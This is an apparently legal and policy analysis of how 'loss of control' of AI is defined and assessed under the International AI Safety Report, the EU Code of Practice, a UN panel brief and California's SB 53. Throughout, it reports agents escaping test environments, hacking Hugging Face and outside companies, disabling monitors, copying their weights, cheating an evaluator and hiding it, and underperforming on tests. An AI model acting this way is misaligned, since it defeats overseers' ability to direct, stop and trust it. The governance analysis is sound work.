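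Some of the evidence in that section bears on passive loss. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In a clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. Both results concern individuals, so they are only partial evidence about institutions, such as a government department that has let its ability to make decisions without AI decline.

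The interim report listed pressure to delegate decisions among the causes of loss of control, directly after its definition. The January 2025 edition introduced the term "passive loss of control" but noted that few people had studied it. The 2026 edition left it out of the scope of the section on loss of control. This change brings the section closer to instrumental convergence, which gives no reason to expect passive loss of control. However, a developer who follows the 2026 section alone will not assess the passive kind.

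### Three conditions instead of two

The January 2025 edition made the likelihood of active loss of control depend on two factors: whether AI systems develop capabilities that could undermine human control, and whether they use them. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions in the 2026 edition:

- The AI system has sufficient capabilities to undermine human control.
- It has a propensity to use them in ways that lead to a loss of control.
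- People deploy it in an environment where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to cause harm.

The 2025 report mentioned the environment as a qualification, because the capabilities a system needs depend on its surroundings and on the safeguards in place. Treating the environment as a separate condition gives developers something they can change without changing the model. Bengio and colleagues divide it into criticality (how important the connected systems are), access (the channels through which the AI system can affect the world, such as the internet) and permissions (what it is authorised to do, such as running code or making payments). An AI system with access to cloud computing might be able to copy itself to new machines, while a customer service chatbot built on the same model would have no opportunity to do so.

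A model can meet the propensity condition through misalignment, which is the more common worry, or because someone tells it to undermine control. That person might act out of malice or from a belief that humans should have less control over AI. Bengio and colleagues add that people who grow attached to AI systems might want to free them from restrictions.

These conditions explain how a loss of control could come about but do not define one, so finding all three shows only that there is a risk. The third is also worded too narrowly, because it assumes that the AI system has been deployed. OpenAI's agents were still in a test environment when they broke into Hugging Face.

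### From ten capabilities to seven

Both full editions contain a table of capabilities that could help an AI system undermine control. The 2025 table has ten entries and the 2026 table has seven.

| Capability | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent capabilities (planning, using tools, pursuing long-term goals) | Listed | Listed |
| Deception | Listed | Listed, and now expressly includes false beliefs about the system's own objectives and actions |
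| Theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want) | Listed | Listed |
| Situational awareness (using information about itself and its context) | Listed | Listed, with knowing that it is being tested as an example |
| Persuasion | Listed | Listed |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Listed | Listed |
| Evading oversight | Listed as "scheming" | Listed as "oversight evasion" |
| AI development | Listed | Not in the table |
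| Offensive cyber capabilities | Listed | Not in the table |
| General research and development | Listed | Not in the table |

In the 2025 report, "scheming" meant identifying ways to achieve goals that involve evading oversight. The later term, "oversight evasion", means behaviours that circumvent or disable monitoring mechanisms. A model that works out in its reasoning how to get past a monitor, but doesn't do it, meets the 2025 definition of scheming but not the definition of oversight evasion. Oversight evasion arguably also includes cases that involve no scheming, such as a model breaking a monitor while clearing disk space.

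The new term, "oversight evasion", is easier to test for because an evaluator can check whether a monitor still works without first establishing what the model was trying to achieve. Tone may also have been a reason for the change, since the 2025 edition warned readers not to infer human thought from words such as "scheming". But the new term describes a behaviour, which makes it an odd entry in a table of capabilities. If a model disables a monitor only when a tester orders it to, the test demonstrates a capability and gives no evidence of a propensity, yet the term would apply equally well if the model had acted unprompted. A test report that uses the term should therefore include the instructions the model received.

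The three missing entries are a more serious omission, although Bengio and colleagues label their table a non-exhaustive selection. They still cover two of the three elsewhere in the section, where they mention that automating AI research could accelerate loss of control and that an AI system might use offensive capabilities to stop others from regaining control. The third, general research and development, no longer appears in the section.

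AI development deserved to stay in the table because, as noted in the 2025 table's caption, an AI system that can modify itself or build better ones can acquire capabilities it lacks. The case for keeping cyber capabilities is even stronger. In the interim report, Bengio had listed finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities among four capabilities that could disproportionately raise the risk. Cyber capabilities were gone from the table in February 2026, and by July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face through a previously unknown vulnerability. Developers do test for cyber capabilities, but often with human attackers in mind. An evaluator who used the table's seven entries as a checklist for loss of control would have missed the capability that mattered most in the Hugging Face case.

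### The theorems drop out

The interim report and the January 2025 edition both covered the mathematical results on power-seeking and the limits of those results. Bengio noted in 2024 that developers can influence a model's goals, though most of this research treats them as random. He also cited philosophical work suggesting that a random goal does not imply all of the feared behaviours, and described the evidence from more realistic settings as weak.

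The 2025 edition illustrated the idea with an AI system whose only goal is to fetch coffee and which therefore has an incentive to make itself difficult to switch off. It cautioned that some of the main models wrongly assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely. It added that many rely on the concept of an AI system's "goals", which nobody can yet observe directly in a general-purpose model.

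The 2026 section on loss of control mentions neither the theorems nor the caveats. It also drops the sentence in the 2025 section's opening summary that credited "empirical and mathematical research" with gradually advancing the debate over how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues now say only that a misaligned system might conceal its actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goal. This is still instrumental reasoning, but it concerns a system that already has a bad goal and doesn't include the claim that very different goals would lead to the same behaviour.

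The 2026 section replaces the theory with more laboratory evidence. Models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", and in at least one study a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers. This change is reasonable for a scientific assessment, since the theorems were always far removed from real models. But experiments on particular models cannot explain why anyone should expect the same behavior from the next one, which the theory was meant to explain. The 2025 edition, with its caveats, is the better source for a drafter who wants to cite the Report in support of treating power-seeking as a general tendency, because the 2026 section does not make that case.

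### Long autonomous operation since February 2026

Loss of control would probably require an AI system to carry out complex plans over a long period. Bengio and colleagues wrote that long-term autonomous operation "is not yet feasible". They wrote that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles.

That judgement was already becoming outdated when it was published. At a summit session on 20 February 2026, someone asked Bengio what had changed since the previous edition. According to a summary in dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he pointed to agents that can work for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with one another.

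The usual measure is the "50% time horizon", which is how long a human would take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported in October 2025 that this had risen from 18 minutes to over 2 hours within a year on a set of software and reasoning tasks. The Second Key Update (Bengio, 2025) came a month later and dealt with safeguards and risk management.

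In July 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a separate body that Bengio co-chairs, cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. Starting from 2 hours in October 2025, the length would reach between 8 and 23 hours by December 2026, or roughly one to three working days. This is an extrapolation, but it is hard to reconcile with "not yet feasible".

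Events that summer suggest the same thing. According to the Panel's page for its thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions between May and July. They also communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, all without a human directing the individual steps.

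By California's account, the attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days, but it involved a changing group of agents, so it does not show that one agent can hold to a plan for that long. The time horizon does not show this either, since it measures how much work a task would take a human, not how long an agent can keep going. But agents that find a way past network restrictions have adapted to an obstacle, which Bengio and colleagues said agents often could not do. They also found that AI systems had persisted against attempts to shut them down only in certain laboratory settings. The incident does not contradict that finding, because people did stop the agents.

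### A broader definition from the United Nations

The February 2026 edition is the latest in the series, but the UN Panel, which Bengio also heads, published a newer definition in its brief on the incident on 21 September 2026. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives the brief's definition: control is lost when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously.

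This definition covers temporary loss of control, even if it lasts only an afternoon and is easily reversed. The word "reliably" broadens the definition further, because an operator who can stop an agent only three times out of four cannot stop it reliably. The brief treats severe loss of control as a further possibility and does not estimate its probability or timing. Loss of control can therefore vary in severity under this definition, whereas the Report's 2026 definition includes only severe cases.

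In the press release, Bengio changes the Report's three conditions to a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He says that all three "came together in a real system, not a laboratory". His version fits an escape from a test much better than the Report's does, because an environment that "allows" something need not be a deployment. But a "misaligned goal" is narrower than the Report's harmful propensity, because it leaves out an AI system that undermines control on someone's instructions.

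Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute that the incident was about the model's goals. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they object that the Panel treats a failure of corporate and environmental oversight mainly as a failure of alignment, and so turns a question of company liability into a technical one. They have a point about emphasis, but the Panel concedes in its own press release that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, and the environment is one of Bengio's three conditions. A definition based only on whether humans could direct, constrain or stop the AI system does not establish who was at fault if they couldn't.

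Bengio has used the term more carefully than some headlines. *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026), an essay published twelve days before the brief, called the recent incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control. The word "preview" fits the Report's definition, under which loss of control would be extremely costly or impossible to reverse. Under the Panel's definition, there is a good argument that loss of control had already happened.

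## Assessing loss of control under the EU Code of Practice

In July 2025, Samwald and colleagues described loss of control in Appendix 1.4 of the EU Code of Practice as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The UN Panel's definition, which came fourteen months later, is also built around the word "reliably". The Code's definition has only one other sentence, which lists what the risk may emerge from. Signatories have to base a risk assessment on these two sentences. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page has the official PDF and names the signatories. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

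### Reading the definition closely

"Humans" has to mean whoever is running the model, not just its developer. Otherwise every release of downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would be a loss of control, because the developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. A drawback of this reading is that a stolen model does not count as a loss of control while the thieves can control it, which is also true under the Report's later definitions. The Code deals with theft separately, as a security problem.

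The word "losing" implies that people had the ability to begin with. Nobody has ever been able to direct a language model perfectly, so a chatbot that answers in English when told to use French is not an example of loss of control.

The word "or" means that one failure is enough. A model that stops on command but whose behavior defeats retraining would qualify, because people can no longer modify it. In the Hugging Face hack, people eventually stopped the agents, but until then the agents did things that nobody at OpenAI had directed. A similar incident at Google is harder to classify. The journalist Joana Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it believed were within the test's scope. That sounds more like a misunderstanding than disobedience,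 but the Code's definition depends on what people can do, not on the model's intent, and an operator cannot reliably direct a model that misreads its limits.

"Reliably" is the hardest word to apply because the Code gives no success rate and no conditions under which a shutdown has to work. The Code instructs signatories to resolve doubts about the appendix in light of the probability and severity of harm, which suggests that the required reliability rises with the risk. One failed stop command in a thousand may be tolerable for a customer service chatbot if its operator can disconnect the server, but it is much less tolerable for an agent that administers the servers. Assessors should therefore write down an acceptable failure rate, and the conditions in which it will be measured, before testing starts. The conditions matter because a failure rate measured when the model has no reason to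 resist shutdown is weak evidence of the rate when it does.

The definition does not require the loss to last. A separate appendix lists being "difficult or impossible to reverse" as a contributing rather than essential characteristic of a systemic risk. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 includes almost the same condition in its definition. A signatory who copies the Report's wording into an EU risk assessment will therefore leave out short losses of control that the Code covers.

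The definition probably also covers passive loss of control. If a benefits agency comes to depend on a model so heavily that it can no longer switch the model off, humans have lost one of the abilities included in the definition. None of the listed sources of risk describes this kind of dependence, but the Code says only that the risks "may" emerge from those sources, which seems to leave room for others.

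### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

None of the eight sources on the list is itself a loss of control. For example, a model that can copy itself but does so only when a tester asks is still under control. The Code includes most of these sources in longer lists of capabilities and propensities, which it describes as non-exhaustive.

| Source named in the definition | In the list of capabilities | In the list of propensities |
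|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent or values | No | Yes, as two entries |
| Self-reasoning | Yes, including knowing when it is being evaluated | No |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | Yes | No |
| Deception | Yes, beside manipulation and persuasion | Yes, as a harmful use of capabilities |
| Resistance to goal modification | No | Yes, if "harmful" |
| Power-seeking behaviour | No | Yes, in quotation marks |
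| Autonomously creating or improving AI | Yes, as automating AI research and development | No |

Samwald and colleagues put "power-seeking" in quotation marks, as they do "hallucinate", "goal-pursuing" and "colluding" in the same list. These words all describe software as if it were a person, so the marks look like a caution about the metaphor, not a doubt about whether the behaviour exists. The term appears without quotation marks in the definition of loss of control, and the glossary doesn't define it, so a signatory has to choose a meaning. Carlsmith's would be a sensible choice because it depends on whether the designers intended the behaviour, whereas applying the mathematical definition requires a distribution of goals that nobody has for a commercial model.

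The word "harmful" is a useful qualifier for resistance to goal modification because developers train models to resist users who try to talk them out of their safety rules. Without it, a model that resists these attempts well would count as having a risky propensity. The definition of loss of control omits the word, presumably for brevity, and an assessor should interpret the definition as if it included it.

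The capability list also includes items that the definition omits, such as evading human oversight, long-horizon planning, operating autonomously and, at the top of the list, offensive cyber capabilities. In this respect the Code is a better checklist than the Report's 2026 table. A signatory who worked through the Code's list before July 2026 would have had to consider whether a model could hack its way out of a test environment.

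The Code lists affordances with other features of a model's surroundings, such as access to tools and computing power, weak infrastructure security and interactions with other AI systems. The list also includes the level of human oversight, with "degree of model autonomy" as an example. But the Code counts operating autonomously as a capability too, so it uses "autonomy" both for what a model can do alone and for how much people let it do alone.

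Deception is the only one of the eight sources that the glossary defines. It means behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", including behaviours that evade oversight in pursuit of a goal, such as a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. The definition does not require intent to mislead, so a model that gives every user the same wrong answer arguably deceives them. The part about evading oversight is broader still, because under the glossary whatever follows "including" is part of a term's minimum meaning. A model that disables a monitor to finish its task therefore counts as deceptive even if nobody forms a false belief. The January 2025 edition of the Report had separate entries for deception and "scheming", which the Code combines under "deception". An evaluator who reports "deception" under the Code should say which part of the definition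 applies.

### What the drafting removed

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, had a single line on loss of control, about being unable to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI, and listed automated AI research as a separate risk. By the third draft, in March 2025, the loss of control entry was a paragraph long and included automated AI research. It referred to an inability to oversee and control autonomous models that could result in large-scale threats to safety or security, or in other systemic risks.

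The final text kept automated research as a source but cut the large-scale threats from the definition. It also cut "autonomous" and "oversee". Without "autonomous", the definition can cover a model that only advises people. Cutting "oversee" matters more, because an operator who can stop a model at any moment but cannot see what it is doing has arguably lost nothing that the final text lists. In practice, such an operator would not know when to stop it. An assessor can deal with this through the word "reliably", by arguing that a shutdown that comes days too late is not reliable.

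### Whether a signatory can leave it out

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is much narrower than the Code's wording on control. It requires a significant impact on the Union market, the potential to spread at scale, and a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An agent that ignores a stop command for ten minutes in a sealed laboratory is unlikely to meet this definition.

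Every signatory with a model in this class has to identify loss of control as a risk and analyse it, even if the model fails this test. The Code's procedure for identifying risks has two branches. In one, signatories compile possible risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, examine their characteristics, and keep those that are systemic. In the other, they add the four risks specified in Appendix 1.4, including loss of control, without applying any filter.

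The Code still refers signatories to the Act's definition when they are in doubt about the appendix, which helps them decide which scenarios deserve attention and how much. Because the same model may later run in thousands of companies, the ten-minute failure in the laboratory is evidence about a systemic risk, though it is not one on its own.

A signatory can do without external evaluators for a model that resembles an earlier one if the model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks and the signatory foresees no materially different scenario. The signatory can reach that conclusion only after identifying the risk and comparing the two models.

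A company that has not signed the Code is bound only by the Act, so it has more room to argue that loss of control is not a systemic risk of its particular model. It would have to counter recital 110 of the Act, which repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about unintended issues of control and also mentions models that copy themselves. Recitals guide interpretation but impose no duties, so the argument might succeed, but few compliance leads would want to rely on it.

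### From scenario to Model Report

Suppose a signatory is about to release a coding agent that can work for days on a customer's servers. The signatory already needs a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk. It must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, within five business days of approving the framework. The assessment of the new model then goes roughly as follows.

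The company identifies loss of control as a risk and writes scenarios for it. In one, the agent finds cloud credentials in a customer's files and starts a second copy of itself so that an interrupted job can continue. In another, the agent alters the logs that its operators use to check its work. The Code requires only that the number and detail of these scenarios be "appropriate".

In the analysis step, the company gathers outside information, such as incident records and forecasts, and runs evaluations of capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. For the copying scenario, a tester could measure capability by ordering the agent to copy itself. To gather evidence of propensity, the tester could leave credentials where the agent can find them, give it an unrelated task and observe what it does. Checking the customers' network settings would establish the affordance. The Code of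 Practice also requires open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and evaluators must reduce the risk that the model deceives them by underperforming. The appendix on evaluations suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Independent external evaluators must also take part, unless the exemption for similar models applies or an early search finds nobody qualified.

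The company combines these results into an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. It may use numbers or a scale as simple as "moderate" and "critical". The simple scale is probably better for a risk with so few precedents, because numbers would imply more precision than the evidence supports.

The signatory then compares the model with its acceptance criteria. For the four specified systemic risks, these criteria must include tiers, while for other systemic risks the signatory may use another kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. Including propensities in the tiers is optional. This is a strange choice for loss of control, because several of its listed sources are propensities. A company could satisfy the rule with a threshold for self-copying and never set a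 limit on how often its model disobeys. In the rule's favour, propensities are harder to measure, because a model that recognises a test can hide them, and a threshold that a model can pass by behaving well only during testing would be worse than one based on capabilities alone.

If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. Mitigations could include monitoring the agent's outputs, releasing it first to vetted customers, or training it to refuse certain requests. The security appendix calls for sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies out its own weights.

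Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. In the Report, the company must explain why the risk is acceptable and what conditions would make that justification fail. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to submit only flattering transcripts. The company normally has to update the Report every six months for its most capable models.

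The Code requires companies to complete the full process before release and again when something undermines the earlier justification. During development, it requires lighter tests throughout, at trigger points the company chooses, such as a given amount of training or a new affordance. OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face during development, when the full process might not yet have been due.

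### How three companies set thresholds

The frameworks that three signatories published in 2025 turned loss of control into quite different tests.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came closest to the Code. Its September 2025 update described misaligned models that might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down, which are the same three verbs the Code uses, in the same order. The framework set two thresholds for "instrumental reasoning". A model reached the lower one when it understood its situation and could get around basic oversight well enough that, without further mitigations, Google could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. At the higher one, monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning, was no longer enough to rule this out.

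OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which predates the final Code, had no threshold for loss of control itself. The nearest category was AI self-improvement, where a model counted as "High" if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI listed autonomous replication, deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards among its "research categories", which it studied without setting thresholds.

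The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also included a threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. If a model reached this threshold, Anthropic would have to make a case about the risks from models that pursue misaligned goals.

Automated research is a defensible but indirect proxy for loss of control. The Code names it as a source of loss of control, and a model that can do a researcher's job probably has the planning and technical skills to cause harm. However, neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's threshold measures whether anyone can stop the model, and a model well below both could still break out of a badly built sandbox. Google's levels address control directly, but their test depends on what the company "cannot rule out", which is a judgement about its own confidence and difficult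 for an outsider to repeat.

Companies revise these documents often, and the Code lets them publish a summary instead of the full text. A regulator should therefore work from the AI Office's copy.

### Which incidents start a deadline

The reporting rules in the Code do not use the term "loss of control". What matters is the harm to which the model's involvement led, directly or indirectly:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
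- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including when a model copies out its own weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights obligations.

The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. After the initial report, the company has to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code defines "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights as access to them, or their transfer, from secure storage by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor, so access counts even if the weights are never transferred.

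The hypothetical events from the comparison of the Report's three editions show that the definition and the deadlines are largely unrelated.

| Event | Loss of control under the Code? | Initial report due |
|---|---|---|
| Operators stop a runaway agent within an hour by revoking its passwords | Arguably, since they could stop it but not direct it | None, unless it caused a listed harm |
| Thieves run a stolen model and nobody can find them | No, the thieves control it | Five days |
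| A model copies itself throughout a cloud provider, and only a week-long shutdown of the provider would remove it | Yes, nobody can reliably shut it down | Five days, or two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |
| For a month nobody knows how to stop an escaped agent, then an engineer finds a cheap fix | Yes, for that month | Five days if it escaped through a serious security breach |
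| A benefits agency relies on an AI system that it can no longer check or replace | Probably, if it cannot switch the model off | Fifteen days if it infringes fundamental rights obligations, otherwise none |

If a company loses control of a model but none of the listed harms occurs, the event is at most a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Code sets no reporting deadline for near misses, but they can oblige a signatory to reassess its Framework or update its Model Report.

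The five-day rule has a legal weakness. Where the Code and the Act both use a term, the Act's definition prevails. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a "serious incident" by four kinds of harm, which are roughly those covered by the other three deadlines and do not include a cybersecurity breach. A provider could therefore argue that a breach that hurt nobody and damaged nothing of value was not a serious incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. It also says that OpenAI disclosed the hack to the AI Office. However, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post.

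### What the AI Office has issued

The AI Office's publications mostly concern how to test and report. The Commission has released a template for reporting serious incidents with these models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the template as giving providers a concrete view of what accountability looks like. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, and the Office has since asked experts for input on "embedded" evaluations (European Commission, *Call for participants*). The Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to keep their application of the Code consistent. The taskforce would be a natural place to agree on what "reliably" means.

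On 9 October 2026 the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, held a special meeting to discuss what the European Commission, in its meeting notice, called "incidents of loss of control of models". The notice is the best official clue to how the Commission interprets the term. In it, the Commission describes loss of control as something that has already happened. This fits the Code's wording, which does not require the loss to be lasting, but would be hard to reconcile with the Report's. A meeting notice is not legal guidance, however, and a company could fairly object if the Commission treated it as such.

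### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to fine providers, demand information from them, evaluate their models and order corrective measures. The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The tone changed in September, when a Commission spokesman told providers to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even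 recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the Office began examining the escapes. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing, had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), relaying a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that the Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Office's requests to providers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. A company can answer questions on these topics without conceding that it lost control of a model.

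The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, since both companies' models escaped during tests. Lawyers whom Constantin cites say that this exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, so an accidental escape does not count, even if the agent attacks a real company. By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted that they should manage systemic risk throughout development, including before release. That makes it awkward for them to argue that testing is outside the Commission's remit, although a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope.

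The Commission may try to avoid the problem by focusing on risk assessment instead of the escape. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing to formally investigate both companies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests for information and is still assessing the replies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January.

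## Deciding what counts under California's SB 53

Under the EU Code, a company can meet its reporting deadlines without deciding whether it lost control of a model. SB 53 sometimes requires that decision, because one of the four kinds of event that a frontier developer must report is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The enacted text in AGORA defines twelve terms, including "property" and "model weight", but does not define "loss of control" or "control".

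### Four phrases and their conditions

SB 53 has four phrases for a model that escapes human direction, each with its own conditions.

| Phrase in the statute | What depends on it | Harm required | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Which catastrophic risks a large developer must assess and manage | A foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | None |
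| "Loss of control" | Whether to report an incident | At least one death or bodily injury | The loss of control caused the injury |
| "Deceptive techniques" that subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring" | Whether to report an incident | None | It happened outside a test designed to elicit it, and it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| "Circumventing oversight mechanisms" | What a large developer must manage when it uses its own models | The same as for catastrophic risk | The risk comes from internal use |

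The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion applies to harm that a developer can foresee. A harmless sandbox escape can therefore still matter for risk assessment if it shows that a far worse escape is foreseeable, and the statute leaves the developer to judge whether it does.

"Evading" describes something a model does, so it covers only active loss of control, while "loss of control" also covers the passive kind. If ambulance dispatchers came to rely on a model they could no longer overrule, and a patient died as a result, the developer might have to report the death even though the model never evaded anyone. The words "developer or user" mean evading either is enough. A model that ignores a customer's stop command meets the description even if its developer could still shut it down.

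A large developer can also identify a "catastrophic risk" without considering whether a model has evaded control. The definition covers a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" if it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This is the nearest thing in SB 53 to a test of autonomy. The word "autonomy" appears only once in the definitions, in the description of an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". For hacking agents, the oversight wording is easier to apply than "evading the control", and the harm threshold is the same.

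### What "loss of control" probably means

California courts usually start with the ordinary meaning of an undefined term. A driver can lose control of a car for two seconds, so a loss of control probably doesn't have to last or be hard to reverse. The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* would exclude such a brief loss.

If the ordinary meaning is unclear, a court may look at the material legislators had when considering the bill. The best evidence is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. It describes loss of control as scenarios where "models operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer". One of its examples is a program that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and catching fire instead of finishing the race. Another is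 GPT-4, which tried during testing to hire a human to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website, and claimed to be a person with impaired vision. The analysis favours a broad reading because it counts both pursuing a goal in a way nobody wanted and deceiving someone to get around a safeguard as loss of control.

How broadly a court reads "loss of control" matters most when someone has already been hurt. Suppose a model that directs warehouse robots misreads an instruction, and a robot breaks a worker's wrist before the supervisor stops it. If loss of control means that nobody can stop the model, this incident doesn't qualify. On the broader reading, the supervisor lost control for a few seconds, so the developer has to report it. A cautious developer would report it, since these reports are exempt from the state's public records law and a large developer that fails to file a required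 report risks a penalty.

Causation may be just as contentious. A catastrophic risk exists if the developer's work would "materially contribute" to the harm, but a loss of control is reportable only if it is "causing" death or injury. If a runaway agent takes down a hospital's booking system and a patient dies after a delayed operation, the agent plainly contributed to the death. Whether it caused the death is a legal question, which the company has 15 days to decide.

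### A decision procedure for reporting

A frontier developer could work through the reporting rules in this order.

1. Check that the model is a frontier model, meaning that its training used more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer's revenue makes no difference to the duty to report.
2. Find out whether the incident killed or injured anyone. If so, it is reportable if a loss of control caused the harm. It is also reportable if the harm resulted from unauthorised access to the model's weights, or from someone altering them or copying them out.
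3. Find out whether a catastrophic risk materialised. For a loss of control, this adds only incidents that cause more than $1 billion in property damage without injuring anyone, since step 2 covers any injury.
4. If there was no such harm, check whether the model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. That is reportable if it happened outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.
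5. If step 2, 3 or 4 applies, report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident.
6. If the incident also poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The committee's September analysis treats this as an addition to the 15-day report, not a replacement for it.

Step 6 has a serious flaw because the 24-hour deadline applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose an agent is interfering with a hospital's ventilators, its operators cannot stop it, and no patient has come to harm yet. The risk of death is imminent, but under the loss-of-control test there is no incident until the agent hurts someone. Before the first injury, only the deception test or property damage above $1 billion could start the 24 hours. A developer would presumably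 call the hospital anyway, but SB 53 would not require it to.

Step 3 has a smaller gap. A "catastrophic risk" must be foreseeable, so a developer could argue that it need not report a $2 billion loss that nobody could have foreseen, because no catastrophic risk had materialised.

The deception test in step 4 is the only one that can identify a dangerous model before it does harm, but it is the hardest to apply. The model must deceive its developer, so deceiving a customer or openly switching off a monitor doesn't count. The statute also gives no baseline for measuring "materially increased" risk. The developer's latest risk assessment would be a sensible baseline, and an increase would be material if the incident would have changed the assessment's conclusion. A developer could still argue that a coding model that falsified a log is far from causing 50 deaths, and the statute's wording partly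 supports that argument.

The 15-day reporting period runs from "discovering the critical safety incident". The statute does not specify whether a company discovers an incident when it learns what happened or when it realises that the event qualifies. If a company learns of an escape in March and of a resulting injury in May, the period can reasonably start in May, because the company had nothing to report before then. A May start is harder to defend if the company knew all the facts in March and took until May to classify them.

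### Models in internal use

SB 53 requires a developer to issue a transparency report when it deploys a model. Making a model available to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. Other duties apply before release.

A large developer's framework has to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before using a model extensively internally. The company sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

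For loss of control, these summaries could be more useful than incident reports, because they do not depend on anyone getting hurt. If an engineer finds that an internal agent has been disabling its monitor, that finding belongs in the next assessment if it bears on catastrophic risk. But the statute requires only a summary, and the company decides what is relevant.

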